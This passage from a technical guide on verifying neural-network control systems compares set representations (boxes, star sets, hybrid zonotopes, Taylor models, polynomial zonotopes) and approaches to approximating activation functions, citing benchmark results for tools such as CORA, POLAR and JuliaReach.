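ReachLP tracks how the input depends on the state only within each control step. At the end of the step, it stores the reachable set as a box or as a polytope whose sides have fixed directions, so the wrapping effect remains. Adding sides makes the polytope tighter, but computation time grows in proportion to their number.

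### Boxes with redundant variables

Boxes become tighter if the verifier also bounds some combinations of the state variables. Suppose x₁ and x₂ both lie in [0, 2], and the verifier has found separately that x₁ + x₂ lies in [3, 4]. Then x₁ must be at least 3 − 2 = 1, which halves its range. The sum is a redundant variable, because x₁ and x₂ already determine it.

In Moore's rotating square, adding the variables x₁ + x₂ and x₁ − x₂ removes the box's 16-fold growth over a full turn. A rotation by 45 degrees turns each of the four quantities into a multiple of another, so all four ranges stay exact. At most other angles, the two added variables reduce the growth but do not remove it.

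The verifier gets the tightest bounds from such variables by solving two linear programs for every variable, original or added, each time it refines the box. Gould, Harapanahalli and Coogan (2025), in *Automatic and Scalable Safety Verification using Interval Reachability with Subspace Sampling*, replace the linear programs with interval arithmetic on a limited selection of the linear relations between the variables. They prove that adding a variable never loosens the refined bounds. The table gives their results for the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two variables.

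| Added variables | Linear programs: time | Final size | Interval arithmetic: time | Final size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 5.8 s | 29.4 | 0.026 s | 29.4 |
| 4 | 14.4 s | 3.99 | 0.021 s | 4.78 |
| 6 | 23.6 s | 1.32 | 0.027 s | 1.66 |

With six added variables, interval arithmetic was almost 900 times faster and its final bound was 26% larger.

The advantage shrinks as the system grows, because the computation per refinement can rise with the fourth power of the number of added variables. Gould and colleagues also analysed a line of vehicles avoiding an obstacle, with four state variables and two added variables per vehicle. For three vehicles, their method took 0.03 seconds and CORA's zonotopes took 3.1 seconds. For twelve vehicles, their method took 35 seconds and CORA's zonotopes took 12.9 seconds. Plain boxes took less than 0.03 seconds in every case but never proved safety. None of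 these systems contains a neural network, so a learned controller would add the time needed to bound the network.

### Splitting star sets at undecided neurons

A verifier can avoid the triangle's error by treating a neuron's positive and negative inputs separately. *Extending Neural Network Verification to a Larger Family* (2023) describes the exact algorithm. After applying a layer's weights, the verifier splits the star set in two at each neuron whose input can be either positive or negative. It leaves the part with positive inputs unchanged and sets the neuron's output to zero in the other part.

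In the small example, one part has x in [0, 1] with neuron outputs (x, 0), and the other has x in [−1, 0] with neuron outputs (0, −x). On both parts the controller with doubled weights outputs exactly −x, so the width in the last row of the comparison falls from 1 to 0. Two undecided neurons can produce up to four parts, but these two always switch together, so there are only two. The limit on the number of parts grows exponentially with the number of undecided neurons, and other neurons don't affect it.

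NNV has three settings, which *Towards Verified and Targeted Explanations through Formal Methods* (2026) orders from tightest to loosest as exact, approximate and relaxed. The approximate setting keeps a single star set per layer, and the relaxed setting has a parameter that allows further looseness.

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) reports measurements on ACAS Xu, a family of networks for aircraft collision avoidance. On average, exact star sets were 19 times faster than Reluplex, an early exact solver, and approximate star sets were 118 times faster. This suggests that exact analysis took roughly six times as long as approximate analysis on these networks. Those tests evaluated each network only once, but in a control loop every star set can split again at each control step. If every set split into four at each step, one set would become about a million after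 ten steps.

### Hybrid zonotopes

A hybrid zonotope stores all the pieces in one formula by adding binary factors, which can only be −1 or 1:

c + G_c ξ + G_b η, where A_c ξ + A_b η = b.

Here the continuous factors ξ lie in [−1, 1] and the factors η are binary. Each choice of η gives one constrained zonotope (possibly empty), so a set with n_b binary factors is a union of up to 2^(n_b) constrained zonotopes. Linear maps, Minkowski sums and intersections remain exact.

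*Hybrid Zonotopes Exactly Represent ReLU Neural Networks* (Ortiz, Vellucci and colleagues, 2023) shows that a hybrid zonotope can represent the input-output relation of a ReLU network without error. *Reachability Analysis and Safety Verification of Neural Feedback Systems via Hybrid Zonotopes* (2022) gives the exact reachable set of a closed loop whose plant is linear. However, computing a bound from the set requires solving a mixed-integer linear program, in which some variables can take only discrete values, and the solver has to search the cases that star splitting would have stored. For this reason, *Neural Network Verification with PyRAT* (2024) states that the tool's hybrid zonotopes work only for small networks so far.

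Siefert, Bird and colleagues (2023), in *Reachability Analysis Using Hybrid Zonotopes and Functional Decomposition*, extend the method to nonlinear plants. They build one hybrid zonotope that contains all pairs of current and next states, with straight pieces enclosing functions such as the sine. At each step they intersect it with the current reachable set. For a pendulum whose controller has 50 neurons, the set of pairs has 75 binary factors, so each step adds 75 to the reachable set. They therefore replace the reachable set with a convex enclosure every three steps.

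With a small initial set, the hybrid zonotope method took 312 seconds, while CORA, JuliaReach and POLAR each finished in less than one second. With an initial set five times larger in area, it took 40 minutes but was the only method to complete the run without its error growing out of control. The other tools used their settings for the small set, and Siefert and colleagues found no better ones. NNV succeeded after they split the large set into 160 pieces.

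Computing the convex enclosures took more than 96% of the hybrid zonotope method's running time. Building the sets and computing all the steps took 8 seconds.

### Mixed-integer encodings of nonlinear plants

*OVERT* (2021) applies mixed-integer programming to nonlinear plants by placing piecewise-linear bounds above and below each nonlinear function. Where a function curves upwards, lines between points on the curve bound it from above and tangents bound it from below. The network needs no approximation. A ReLU neuron with input z in [l, u] and output y becomes

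y ≥ z, y ≥ 0, y ≤ z − l(1 − s), y ≤ us,

where s is 0 or 1. Setting s = 1 forces y = z, and s = 0 forces y = 0. The solver then finds the smallest and largest value of each state variable after one control step, and these form the next box. Plant and network share their variables inside the program, so the dependency between state and input survives until the solver returns the box. Symbolic propagation puts several control steps into one program, which delays the loss further.

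*Polyhedral Enclosures* (Akinwande, Sidrane and colleagues, 2025) presents a faster version called OvertPoly. It computes upper and lower bounds for the plant's functions at the points of a grid and connects them across triangles, or their equivalents in higher dimensions. Binary variables select the triangle that contains the state. The table compares OvertPoly with OVERTVerify, the earlier tool based on OVERT, and with CORA's polynomial zonotopes, all on discrete-time plants. Each entry gives the computation time and the final set's volume.

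| Benchmark | OvertPoly | OVERTVerify | CORA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single pendulum | 1.1 s, 0.053 | 0.7 s, 0.052 | 0.7 s, 1.8 |
| Cruise control | 12 s, 0.0134 | 111 s, 0.0132 | 4.8 s, 680,000 |
| TORA | 562 s, 0.67 | 984 s, 0.64 | not verified, 603 |
| Unicycle | 3,941 s, 0.000016 | 16,348 s, 0.0000098 | crashed |

CORA's volumes are sampled estimates, and for the properties it verified, they come from the least precise settings that were sufficient. They are therefore weak evidence of how tight CORA's sets can be. On cruise control, CORA finished first despite its very large volume, because the safe distance depends on only some of the variables.

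The number of neurons predicts solving time poorly. When Akinwande and colleagues trained new TORA controllers, solving took 2 seconds for one the same size as the original, which had taken 562 seconds, and 3 seconds for one with twice as many neurons per layer. They suggest that the new networks are better conditioned. Tighter CROWN bounds reduced the number of undecided neurons in the original TORA controller from 126 to 53, but reduced solving time by only 13%. The volume stayed the same because the network encoding is exact with either set of bounds.

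Leaving irrelevant state equations out of each program cut the time for cruise control from 186 to 12 seconds. An encoding with fewer binary variables cut it by 32% for TORA and 16% for the unicycle.

Shortening the forward analysis also saves time. In *The FABRIC Strategy for Verifying Neural Feedback Systems*, Akinwande, Katz and colleagues (2026) analyse the first 47 of the unicycle's 50 steps forwards. For the last three, they work backwards from the goal to find states that are certain to reach it. The proof succeeds if the forward set lies inside this backward set. A second backward run, from the unsafe region, proves safety.

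| Benchmark, three controllers each | Forward analysis only | FABRIC, both proofs together |
|---|---|---|
| TORA | 2–3 s | 17–26 s |
| Unicycle | 1,158–2,928 s | 521–793 s |
| Attitude control | 5,823–7,223 s | 10,808–14,841 s |

FABRIC was faster only on the unicycle. On attitude control, it proved safety alone in less time than the forward analysis, but took longer to prove that the system reaches its goal.

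### Conditions that favour each choice

For a first attempt on a discrete-time model, a box with CROWN bounds is usually the best choice. It handles deep networks and runs quickly enough to leave time for splitting, at least when few variables are uncertain. If the plant rotates or oscillates, a few redundant variables can help and add little computation. They help most when physical knowledge suggests which ones to add, such as the sums of position and velocity that Gould and colleagues used for their vehicles.

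Zonotopes suit plants with many variables and dynamics that are nearly linear over the current set. They also handle persistent disturbances well because each disturbance only adds generators. Over a long run, however, the added generators make order reduction necessary.

Star sets are worth solving the linear programs they require when the controller uses ReLU and a zonotope narrowly fails to prove the property. Exact splitting is realistic only when few neurons are undecided. If none are, a zonotope already passes through the network without error. OvertPoly's unicycle encoding has 5 undecided neurons, so one pass produces at most 32 star sets. TORA has 126, which raises the limit above 10^37. Exact splitting is not possible for sigmoid and tanh controllers.

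Unions are necessary when the true reachable set is non-convex in a way that affects the specification. If simulated trajectories pass an obstacle on both sides at the same time, any convex enclosure of them will overlap the obstacle. Splitting the initial set is worth trying first. Hybrid zonotopes and mixed-integer encodings are better suited when splitting would need too many pieces, the controller uses ReLU, and the plant has few variables. The largest plant in the OvertPoly and FABRIC experiments had six variables, and its forward analysis took about two hours.

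## Choosing a representation for curved sets

Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes describe a set with polynomials, so they can follow a curved boundary that a box, zonotope or star set has to enclose with flat sides. The two store approximation errors differently, which affects how fast an enclosure grows and how much memory it takes.

### Why reachable sets curve

In the unicycle benchmark, the car's position changes according to x′ = v cos θ and y′ = v sin θ, where v is its speed and θ its heading. Suppose the car starts at the origin and drives for one second at speed 1, with a constant heading between −0.5 and 0.5 radians. Its possible final positions form an arc from (0.88, −0.48) through (1, 0) to (0.88, 0.48). The point (0.88, 0) is halfway between the two ends, so every convex set that contains the arc also contains this point, although the car cannot be there after one second.

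The network bends sets as well. As x runs from −1 to 1, the pairs (x, ReLU(x)) form a line with a kink at zero. With sigmoid or tanh in place of ReLU, they form a curve. Each control step applies the network and the plant to a set that earlier steps have already bent.

A small set curves less, relative to its size, than a large one. Kochdumper and Althoff (2019), in *Sparse Polynomial Zonotopes*, give the example x′ = −x + x² over one second. If the initial state is x = rα, with α in [−1, 1], the two leading terms of their method are

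0.368rα + 0.632r²α².

A polynomial zonotope stores this expression unchanged. A zonotope cannot store α², so the verifier replaces it with ½ + ½α₂, where α₂ is a new factor independent of α.

| Half-width r of the initial set | Range of the two terms | Range with a zonotope | Excess width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | [−0.054, 1] | [−0.368, 1] | 30% |
| 0.1 | [−0.0305, 0.0431] | [−0.0368, 0.0431] | 9% |
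| 0.01 | [−0.00362, 0.00374] | [−0.00368, 0.00374] | 0.9% |

The two terms alone do not enclose all the reachable states. A state that starts at −1 ends at −0.225, outside the range in the first row, so the method adds further sets to cover the change in x² over that second. The excess in the table comes only from losing the link between α and α². A zonotope may therefore be good enough when the initial set is small and the controller keeps the reachable set small.

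### Taylor models

A Taylor model is a polynomial p plus an interval I, called the remainder. It encloses a function f if f(a) lies in p(a) + I for every allowed value of the factors a. A system with several state variables needs one polynomial and one interval for each, so the remainders together form a box. p can be any polynomial approximation of f, not only a Taylor expansion.

The factors usually stand for the initial state, in which case the Taylor model encloses the function that maps the initial state to the current one. Inserting a particular initial state then gives a box that contains the state it leads to. *POLAR* (Huang, Fan and colleagues, 2021) proves this property for the tool of the same name. This property lets the polynomial carry dependency through all the control steps.

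To add two Taylor models, the verifier adds the polynomials and adds the intervals. Multiplication is less accurate. The verifier keeps only the terms of p_f·p_g up to a fixed degree, the order, and collects the others in a polynomial r. The new remainder is

I_f·B(p_g) + B(p_f)·I_g + I_f·I_g + B(r),

where B(p) is an interval that contains the range of p.

A verifier that squares a + 0.1a² ± 0.01 at order 2, with a in [−1, 1], keeps only the first term of the polynomial's exact square, a² + 0.2a³ + 0.01a⁴. The two discarded terms add [−0.2, 0.21] to the remainder and the old remainder contributes about ±0.022, so the remainder grows from ±0.01 to about [−0.22, 0.23]. At order 4 the verifier would discard nothing, and the remainder would be about ±0.022.

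### Polynomial zonotopes

A polynomial zonotope contains all points

c + Σ (α₁^E₁ᵢ · … · α_p^E_pᵢ) gᵢ + Σ βⱼ kⱼ,

where all the factors α and β lie in [−1, 1] and the exponents E are whole numbers. The vectors gᵢ are the dependent generators. One factor α can appear in several of their terms, which is how the set records curvature and dependency. The vectors kⱼ are the independent generators, and each has a factor β of its own. Kochdumper and colleagues illustrate the definition with

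(4, 4) + (2, 0)α₁ + (1, 2)α₂ + (2, 2)α₁³α₂ + (1, 0)β₁.

Without the third generator this would be an ordinary zonotope. The term α₁³α₂ bends it.

Any set described by a Taylor model can be represented exactly as a polynomial zonotope. Each term of the polynomials becomes a dependent generator, and each dimension of the remainder box becomes an independent one. Kochdumper and Althoff also prove that polynomial zonotopes can represent every bounded polytope, including triangles, which ordinary zonotopes cannot represent.

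Computing the exact bounds of a polynomial zonotope would take too long, since the verifier needs bounds for every neuron. The usual shortcut bounds each term separately. A term whose exponents are all even lies between 0 and 1 times its generator, and any other term lies between −1 and 1 times its generator. For 0.368α + 0.632α², the shortcut gives [−0.368, 1], the same range as the ordinary zonotope. The polynomial zonotope is still the better set to carry into the next step, but comparing only these quick bounds after one step may show no gain. Slower methods, such as Bernstein polynomials, can give tighter bounds.

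### How the two carry errors

Taylor models and polynomial zonotopes differ mainly in how a linear map affects their errors. A Taylor model's remainder is always an axis-aligned box, so after each map the verifier must enclose the transformed box in a new one. In Moore's rotating square, the polynomial part rotates exactly, but the remainder grows at the same rate as a box around the whole square would. A polynomial zonotope stores its errors as generators, which the verifier multiplies by the map's matrix like all the others. These errors rotate with the set and do not grow, but each new error requires more storage.

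Kochdumper and colleagues name rapid remainder growth as the main weakness of Verisig 2.0 and POLAR, which both use Taylor models. Huang and colleagues saw an extreme case when they ran Verisig 2.0 on a quadrotor with 12 state variables. The first three control steps took more than five hours, and in the fourth step the remainders of the network's outputs reached 10^15.

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2023) argue for Taylor models in *POLAR-Express* because these enclose the function that maps initial states to reachable states. They point out that a polynomial zonotope encloses only the range of reachable states, since its factors are not the variables of the initial state. In their view, enclosing the function helps with large initial sets, nonlinear plants and long runs. The difference is smaller in practice, because the closed-loop method of Kochdumper and colleagues uses the same dependent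 factors for the state and the control input. It keeps the dependency that matters most within a control step, but loses part of it when order reduction removes generators.

### Symbolic remainders in POLAR

POLAR slows remainder growth by waiting to enclose the transformed remainder in a box. Suppose a layer has weight matrix W, and Q is the diagonal matrix of the linear coefficients in the polynomials that approximate its neurons. An incoming remainder I leaves the layer as QWI, plus whatever the nonlinear terms add. An ordinary Taylor model immediately encloses QWI in a box. POLAR stores the box I and the matrix QW separately, then multiplies QW by the corresponding matrix at the next layer. It computes an interval from the final product only at the end of the network.

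A small example shows the effect. Let two neurons in every layer have

QW = ½ × [1, 1; 1, −1],

where the semicolon separates the rows, and let the incoming remainder be ±0.1 in both variables. Boxing after each layer gives ½(0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1 every time, so the remainder never shrinks. But the product of two such matrices is half the identity matrix. The stored form therefore gives ±0.05 after two layers and ±0.025 after four.

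POLAR still uses interval arithmetic for the nonlinear terms, and it converts the set back to a box at the network's output. The number of matrix operations grows with the square of the number of layers, which matters little for controllers with two or three hidden layers.

Huang and colleagues compared results on the quadrotor with and without symbolic remainders. The table gives the width of the altitude's remainder after 50 control steps, using Taylor models of order 3.

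| Radius of the initial set | Ordinary remainders | Symbolic remainders |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.00052, 273 s | 0.000065, 251 s |
| 0.1 | 0.0018, 352 s | 0.00022, 287 s |
| 0.2 | 0.0090, 721 s | 0.0019, 412 s |

Symbolic remainders were five to eight times narrower, and the runs were also shorter. Huang and colleagues explain that a tighter enclosure leaves a smaller set for the rest of the analysis to process. The full enclosure did not narrow by the same factor, because it includes the range of the polynomial as well as the remainder.

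### Converting between Taylor models and zonotopes

Some tools use Taylor models for the plant and zonotopes for the network because good methods already exist for each. They must then convert sets twice in every control step. *Verification of Neural-Network Control Systems by Integrating Taylor Models and Zonotopes* (Schilling, Forets and Guadalupe, 2021) describes how JuliaReach does this conversion using structured zonotopes, which are the sum of a box and a zonotope with one generator per dimension.

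To convert a Taylor model, JuliaReach keeps the linear part of each polynomial and encloses everything else in the box. Schilling and colleagues' example starts from

p₁ = 1.7 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ + 0.6x₁²
p₂ = 1.2 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ + 0.6x₂².

Each quadratic term lies in [0, 0.6], which is 0.3 ± 0.3. The result is

p₁ = 2.0 − 0.5x₁ + 0.4x₂ ± 0.3
p₂ = 1.5 + 0.3x₁ + 0.8x₂ ± 0.3.

The true range of p₁ is about [1.2, 3.2], and the conversion widens it by 20%, to [0.8, 3.2]. The opposite conversion is exact because the box becomes the remainder.

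JuliaReach limits the loss of precision by converting the state to the looser zonotope only for the network's input. The plant's analysis continues from the original Taylor model of the state, including its quadratic terms, and uses a converted set only for the control inputs. A tool that replaced the whole state after every control step would add the 20% each time.

The published formulas give each input its own factor, which does not appear to be shared with the state. If so, the enclosure can still pair a state with an input that the network would not produce for it. Schilling, a JuliaReach developer, is also an author of the paper by Kochdumper and colleagues that criticizes the tool's conversions.

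### How fast the sets grow

With a quadratic approximation of every neuron, each layer keeps the h dependent generators of a polynomial zonotope and adds one for each square and each pair. As before, the total is

h + h(h + 1)/2.

Many of these terms are equal. With two factors a and b, the terms after one layer are a, b, a², ab and b². The next layer produces a² twice, once from the old a² and once by squaring a. Adding the two generators merges these into one term without changing the set. After three layers the degree is at most 8, and with p factors there are at most C(p + 8, 8) − 1 different terms, where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n.

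| Dependent generators | Start | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two factors, equal terms kept apart | 2 | 5 | 20 | 230 |
| Two factors, equal terms merged | 2 | 5 | 14 | 44 |
| Six factors, equal terms kept apart | 6 | 27 | 405 | 82,620 |
| Six factors, equal terms merged | 6 | 27 | 209 | 3,002 |

The table leaves out the approximation errors, which soon outnumber everything else. If a layer has 20 neurons and none is linear over its input range, it adds 20 independent generators. In the enclosure that Kochdumper and colleagues use, a quadratic layer turns q independent generators into

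q + hq + q(q + 1)/2,

because errors multiply both the dependent terms and each other. Start again from two factors, with 20 such neurons per layer. The second layer then has 350 independent generators, including its own 20 errors, and the third has 66,695. The 44 dependent terms hardly count, and merging does not help with the errors because each has its own factor.

Linear approximations create no products, so using them in some layers is one way to avoid this growth. On the ACAS Xu networks, which have six hidden layers, Kochdumper and colleagues used quadratic approximations in the first two layers and linear ones in the others.

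An older form of polynomial zonotope reserves a generator for every possible term up to a chosen degree, which is 30,045,015 generators for 20 factors and degree 10. To avoid this, Kochdumper and Althoff introduced the sparse form, which stores only the terms that occur.

A Taylor model cannot grow in the same way, because its order limits the number of terms. With six factors and order 4, each polynomial has at most 210 terms, including the constant, and a single interval holds all its errors. The limit also causes the truncation error in the squaring example above.

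### What order reduction discards

When order reduction boxes the shortest generators of a polynomial zonotope, it can remove curvature as well as small errors, because CORA ranks dependent and independent generators together. Consider the curve

x = α + 0.1α², y = α − 0.1α².

The generator of α² is (0.1, −0.1), much shorter than the generator (1, 1) of α. Removing it gives

x = α + 0.05 + 0.05β₁, y = α − 0.05 + 0.05β₂.

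The new set is a straight band. At α = 0 it contains a square of side 0.1, while the curve passes through only the point (0, 0). The quadratic terms cancel in x + y on the curve, so |x + y| never exceeds 2 there, but they no longer cancel in the new set, where |x + y| can reach 2.1.

High-degree terms tend to have short generators, so reduction usually removes them first. A higher polynomial order may therefore not help when the limit on generators is low.

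Repeated reduction also replaces dependent generators with independent ones. This makes later steps looser, because quadratic operations are exact for dependent generators but only enclose the products of independent ones. When the independent part becomes too large, CORA can enclose it in a box and turn the box's sides into new dependent generators. Later steps can then preserve the interactions between the new factors, although these factors are no longer linked to the initial state. Each conversion enlarges the set slightly, so Kochdumper and Althoff warn against converting too often.

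### The 2022 comparison

Kochdumper and colleagues compared four kinds of sets on random networks with two inputs, one hidden layer of 50 neurons and two outputs. Polynomial zonotopes followed the curved output sets most closely. Taylor models captured some of the curvature, while zonotopes and star sets gave convex enclosures. The paper compares the sets only in plots and does not measure tightness. No plot includes all four kinds, because the star sets handled only ReLU and the Taylor models only sigmoid and tanh. The paper attributes the advantage over Taylor models to the way errors are stored and to polynomials that fit the activation functions better. The plots do not separate these two effects, and a Taylor model could also use the better-fitting polynomials.

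The closed-loop results are computation times. The new method is part of CORA.

| Problem and controller | Polynomial zonotopes | Other tools |
|---|---|---|
| Unicycle, ReLU | 3 s | JuliaReach 93 s, Sherlock 526 s |
| TORA, ReLU | 13 s | Sherlock 30 s, JuliaReach 2,040 s |
| Airplane, ReLU | 7 s | JuliaReach 29 s, Sherlock failed |
| Cruise control, ReLU | 2 s | JuliaReach 1 s, Sherlock 4 s |
| Cruise control, tanh | 2 s | POLAR 312 s, Verisig 2.0 1,512 s |
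| B2, tanh | failed | POLAR 3 s |

Kochdumper and colleagues took the other tools' times from earlier papers, so the computers differed. The developers of JuliaReach, POLAR and Verisig 2.0 had measured their own tools, and JuliaReach's developers had also measured Sherlock. A faster processor could easily explain a ratio of two, but not the ratio of 150 on cruise control with tanh.

### The POLAR-Express comparison

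A year later, Wang and colleagues compared POLAR-Express, the successor to POLAR, with six other tools on the same computer and reached the opposite conclusion. They describe POLAR-Express as the fastest and tightest tool overall. The next table lists their times beside the earlier ones.

| Problem and controller | CORA, 2022 | POLAR, 2021 | CORA, 2023 | POLAR-Express, one thread | POLAR-Express, 12 threads |
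|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1, sigmoid | 2 s | 23 s | 6.7 s | 1.1 s | 0.9 s |
| B3, tanh | 3 s | 38 s | 2.4 s | 6.9 s | 4.0 s |
| Cruise control, tanh | 2 s | 312 s | 3.7 s | 4.5 s | 2.8 s |
| Attitude control, sigmoid | | 194 s | 1.9 s | 10.6 s | 8.6 s |

The reversal is only partial. CORA remained faster on B3, attitude control and spacecraft docking, where it took 33.5 seconds and POLAR-Express took 45.5. On cruise control, CORA was faster than POLAR-Express with one thread but slower than POLAR-Express with 12.

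Where the order did change, the main cause was a large improvement in POLAR's times. Yet Wang and colleagues state that single-threaded POLAR-Express is identical to POLAR for networks without ReLU, and none of the four problems in the table uses ReLU. On attitude control, the time fell from 194 to 10.6 seconds, although the task is the same in both papers and both describe the same class of computer. On the quadrotor, it fell only from 1,271 to 1,007 seconds. The papers do not explain the difference. Since the representation did not change, the likely causes are settings and other parts of the code.

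Wang and colleagues tuned the other tools themselves, aiming for enclosures of similar size so that only the times would differ. This is fairer in principle than copying published times, but it depends on how well they knew each tool. They reported that CORA's enclosures of the quadrotor's states missed some simulated trajectories that a sound enclosure would contain. On Benchmark 5, even CORA's simulations differed from those of the other tools. Simulation doesn't use enclosures, so the model or its setup probably differed, which makes CORA's times on that benchmark hard to interpret.

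The choice of which run to time can matter a lot, as JuliaReach shows. JuliaReach normally reports the time of its second run, after a warm-up, but Wang and colleagues reported the first. On their six small benchmarks, it took between 16.6 and 20.4 seconds, whatever the network or plant. Such uniform times suggest a fixed start-up delay, probably because the Julia language compiles code when it first runs. A user who analyses one small system once has to wait those 17 seconds or so, but the delay is irrelevant to someone who runs hundreds of analyses in one session.

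### The unicycle from 2021 to 2026

The unicycle benchmark has the longest record of results. In 2021, Schilling and colleagues needed Taylor models of order 10 to verify it in JuliaReach, and they split the initial set into 24 pieces. Without splitting, JuliaReach could prove that three of the four state variables reached their goal ranges, but the enclosure of y extended slightly below its lower limit of −0.2. Sherlock needed no splitting but had to repeat its analysis for each of the network's two outputs.

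| Result | Time |
|---|---|
| Sherlock, 2021 | 526 s |
| JuliaReach with 24 pieces, 2021 | 93 s |
| CORA, 2022 | 3 s |
| JuliaReach with 21 pieces, ARCH competition 2026 | 7.1 s |
| CORA, ARCH competition 2026 | 8.0 s |
| CROWN-Reach, ARCH competition 2026 | 10.5 s |

In the 2022 comparison, CORA was about 30 times as fast as JuliaReach, but in 2026 JuliaReach was slightly faster. JuliaReach still splits the set into almost as many pieces as in 2022, but its time per piece has fallen from 3.9 to 0.34 seconds, so most of its speedup comes from processing each piece faster. CORA took longer in 2026 than in 2022, but its method may not have become slower, because the computers differ and CORA now also simulates the system before attempting a proof.

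The three tools in the 2026 competition represent sets in different ways, but their running times differ by a factor of less than 1.5. POLAR-Express verifies attitude control 18 times faster than POLAR using the same representation. A tool's first place in a table, particularly an old table, is therefore a poor reason to choose its representation.

### Comparing representations within one tool

Experiments that change only the representation are more informative. Kochdumper and Althoff analysed the Van der Pol oscillator, a nonlinear system with two variables, using the same algorithm and settings for three kinds of sets. The analysis took 9.3 seconds with zonotopes, 13.4 seconds with quadratic zonotopes (limited to degree 2), and 16.5 seconds with sparse polynomial zonotopes. Only the sparse polynomial zonotopes were tight enough to show, without splitting, that trajectories stay close to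 the oscillator's repeating cycle.

On a model of a car's drivetrain with 11 variables, Kochdumper and Althoff allowed splitting so that every kind of set could complete the proof. Zonotopes then took 221 seconds, quadratic zonotopes 93 seconds and sparse polynomial zonotopes 15 seconds. The sparse polynomial zonotopes needed no splitting, which saved more time than their extra computation in each step added. Neither system contains a neural network, so the experiments do not include the growth that network layers cause.

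With a tool that offers both zonotopes and polynomial zonotopes, users can run both on their own system and compare the widths of the resulting sets. If the widths hardly differ after several control steps, curvature is not the main source of looseness, and zonotopes are the better choice because they are simpler. If the polynomial zonotopes are clearly tighter, users can compare their running time with that of zonotopes with splitting.

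With Taylor models, the remainder's width also helps indicate whether symbolic remainders would tighten the enclosure. If the remainder is narrow compared with the range of the polynomial, most of the enclosure's width comes from the polynomial, and symbolic remainders can remove little of it. If the remainder is wide and grows at every control step, errors are accumulating in the remainder box, and symbolic remainders or a change to polynomial zonotopes are more likely to help.

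## Setting how closely each neuron is approximated

A verifier replaces each activation function with a polynomial, and the user can usually set the polynomial's degree, or order. A higher-order polynomial tends to follow the function more closely but adds terms to the set. On some neurons, however, raising the order increases the error, and on others the improvement hardly affects the control input.

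### A polynomial plus an error band

For each neuron, the verifier computes a range [l, u] that contains the input z. It then chooses a polynomial g that stays close to the activation function μ on this range, and computes the smallest and largest values of μ(z) − g(z). The interval between them is the error band. The neuron's output always lies in g(z) plus the band, so the verifier applies g to the set of inputs and adds the band as a new term with its own uncertain factor.

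A ReLU neuron needs this treatment only if l is negative and u is positive. The linear form is

g(z) = u(z − l/2)/(u − l), with a band of ±u|l|/(2(u − l)).

Kochdumper and colleagues print the two ends of this band in the wrong order, so anyone who implements their formulas should check the signs.

They also give a closed-form quadratic for ReLU. It must be zero and flat at l, and must equal u at u, which leaves only one candidate:

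g(z) = u(z − l)²/(u − l)².

To find its error band, the verifier examines the ranges [l, 0] and [0, u] separately. On each one the error is itself a quadratic, so its extremes lie at the ends or where its slope is zero. If u is at least |l|, the width of the band is

ul²/(u − l)² + (u + l)²/(4u).

### Three ReLU intervals

The table gives the width of the band for three input ranges. The last column is for a quadratic fitted by regression, which minimises the average squared error at ten evenly spaced points, including both ends.

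| Input range | Linear | Closed-form quadratic | Quadratic by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| [−1, 1] | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.15 |
| [−1, 3] | 0.75 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| [−1, 9] | 0.90 | 1.87 | 0.79 |

On [−1, 9], the closed-form quadratic has twice the error of the linear form. ReLU bends only at zero and is straight over the nine tenths of the range above it, but a quadratic's slope changes at a constant rate across the whole range. Because the closed form has zero slope at −1 and must reach 9 at the other end, it curves below the straight line between its endpoints. At z = 4.56 it is 1.78 below ReLU.

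Which form is better depends on the ratio of u to |l|. As u grows, the width of the linear band approaches |l|, while that of the quadratic band grows roughly as u/4. The two widths are equal when u is about 4.4 times |l|. When |l| is larger than u, the quadratic band is always narrower, but sometimes only slightly. On [−9, 1], for example, it is 0.81 wide, compared with 0.90 for the linear band.

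A verifier can avoid a poor fit by computing several fits for each neuron and keeping the one with the smallest error, as Kochdumper and colleagues suggest. Choosing between the linear form and the closed-form quadratic gives errors of 0.25, 0.52 and 0.90 on the three ranges. Fitting the quadratic by regression gives a smaller error on all three, so the poor fit on [−1, 9] comes from the closed form, not from quadratics in general.

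A narrower band does not always give tighter output bounds. Kochdumper and colleagues found that the closed form usually enclosed a ReLU network's outputs more tightly than regression did, although its band is wider in the table. One likely reason is that the quick method of bounding polynomial zonotopes bounds each term separately, so a larger quadratic term widens the result. On [−1, 1], the quadratic term is 0.43z² for regression and 0.25z² for the closed form. With the error band included, the quick method gives an output range 1.57 wide for regression and 1.5 wide for the closed form.

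### Sigmoid and tanh

Sigmoid and tanh neurons always need an approximation. The linear form for them uses the smaller of the two slopes at the ends of the range:

a = min(μ′(l), μ′(u)), with a band of width μ(u) − μ(l) − a(u − l).

A second-order Taylor expansion matches the function's value, slope and curvature at the midpoint m:

g(z) = μ(m) + μ′(m)(z − m) + ½μ″(m)(z − m)².

Regression uses the same ten-point fit as for ReLU. Bernstein interpolation of degree k builds its polynomial from the function's values at k + 1 evenly spaced points:

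g(z) = Σ μ(l + s(u − l)/k) · C(k, s) · (z − l)^s (u − z)^(k−s) / (u − l)^k,

where s runs from 0 to k and C(k, s) counts combinations, as before.

The next table compares them for tanh on a wide and a narrow range, both centred on 1. It gives the narrowest band that covers the error.

| Approximation of tanh | On [0, 2] | On [0.9, 1.1] |
|---|---|---|
| Linear form | 0.82 | 0.012 |
| Taylor, order 2 | 0.13 | 0.0002 |
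| Regression, order 2 | 0.034 | 0.00006 |
| Bernstein, degree 2 | 0.14 | 0.0016 |

The linear form does badly on the wide range because tanh has almost levelled off at 2, so the line is nearly flat. A line parallel to the chord between the two end points would need a band of only 0.28. Regression does better than Taylor expansion because it spreads the error over the range, while the Taylor polynomial is very accurate at the midpoint but inaccurate at the ends. Kochdumper and colleagues also found that regression usually outperformed Taylor expansion on sigmoid and tanh networks.

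In practice the bands are wider than in the table, because proving a bound on the error adds a margin. For regression, Kochdumper and colleagues evaluate the error at points spaced closely enough that it can change by at most δ between neighbours, then extend the band by δ at both ends. For tanh on [0, 2] with δ = 0.001, this takes about 2,200 points. The band cannot be narrower than 2δ at any order. In a layer of 100 neurons with output weights of 0.5, this margin alone can add ±0.05 to the control input. If raising the order does not tighten a result, it is worth reducing δ, although this requires more sample points.

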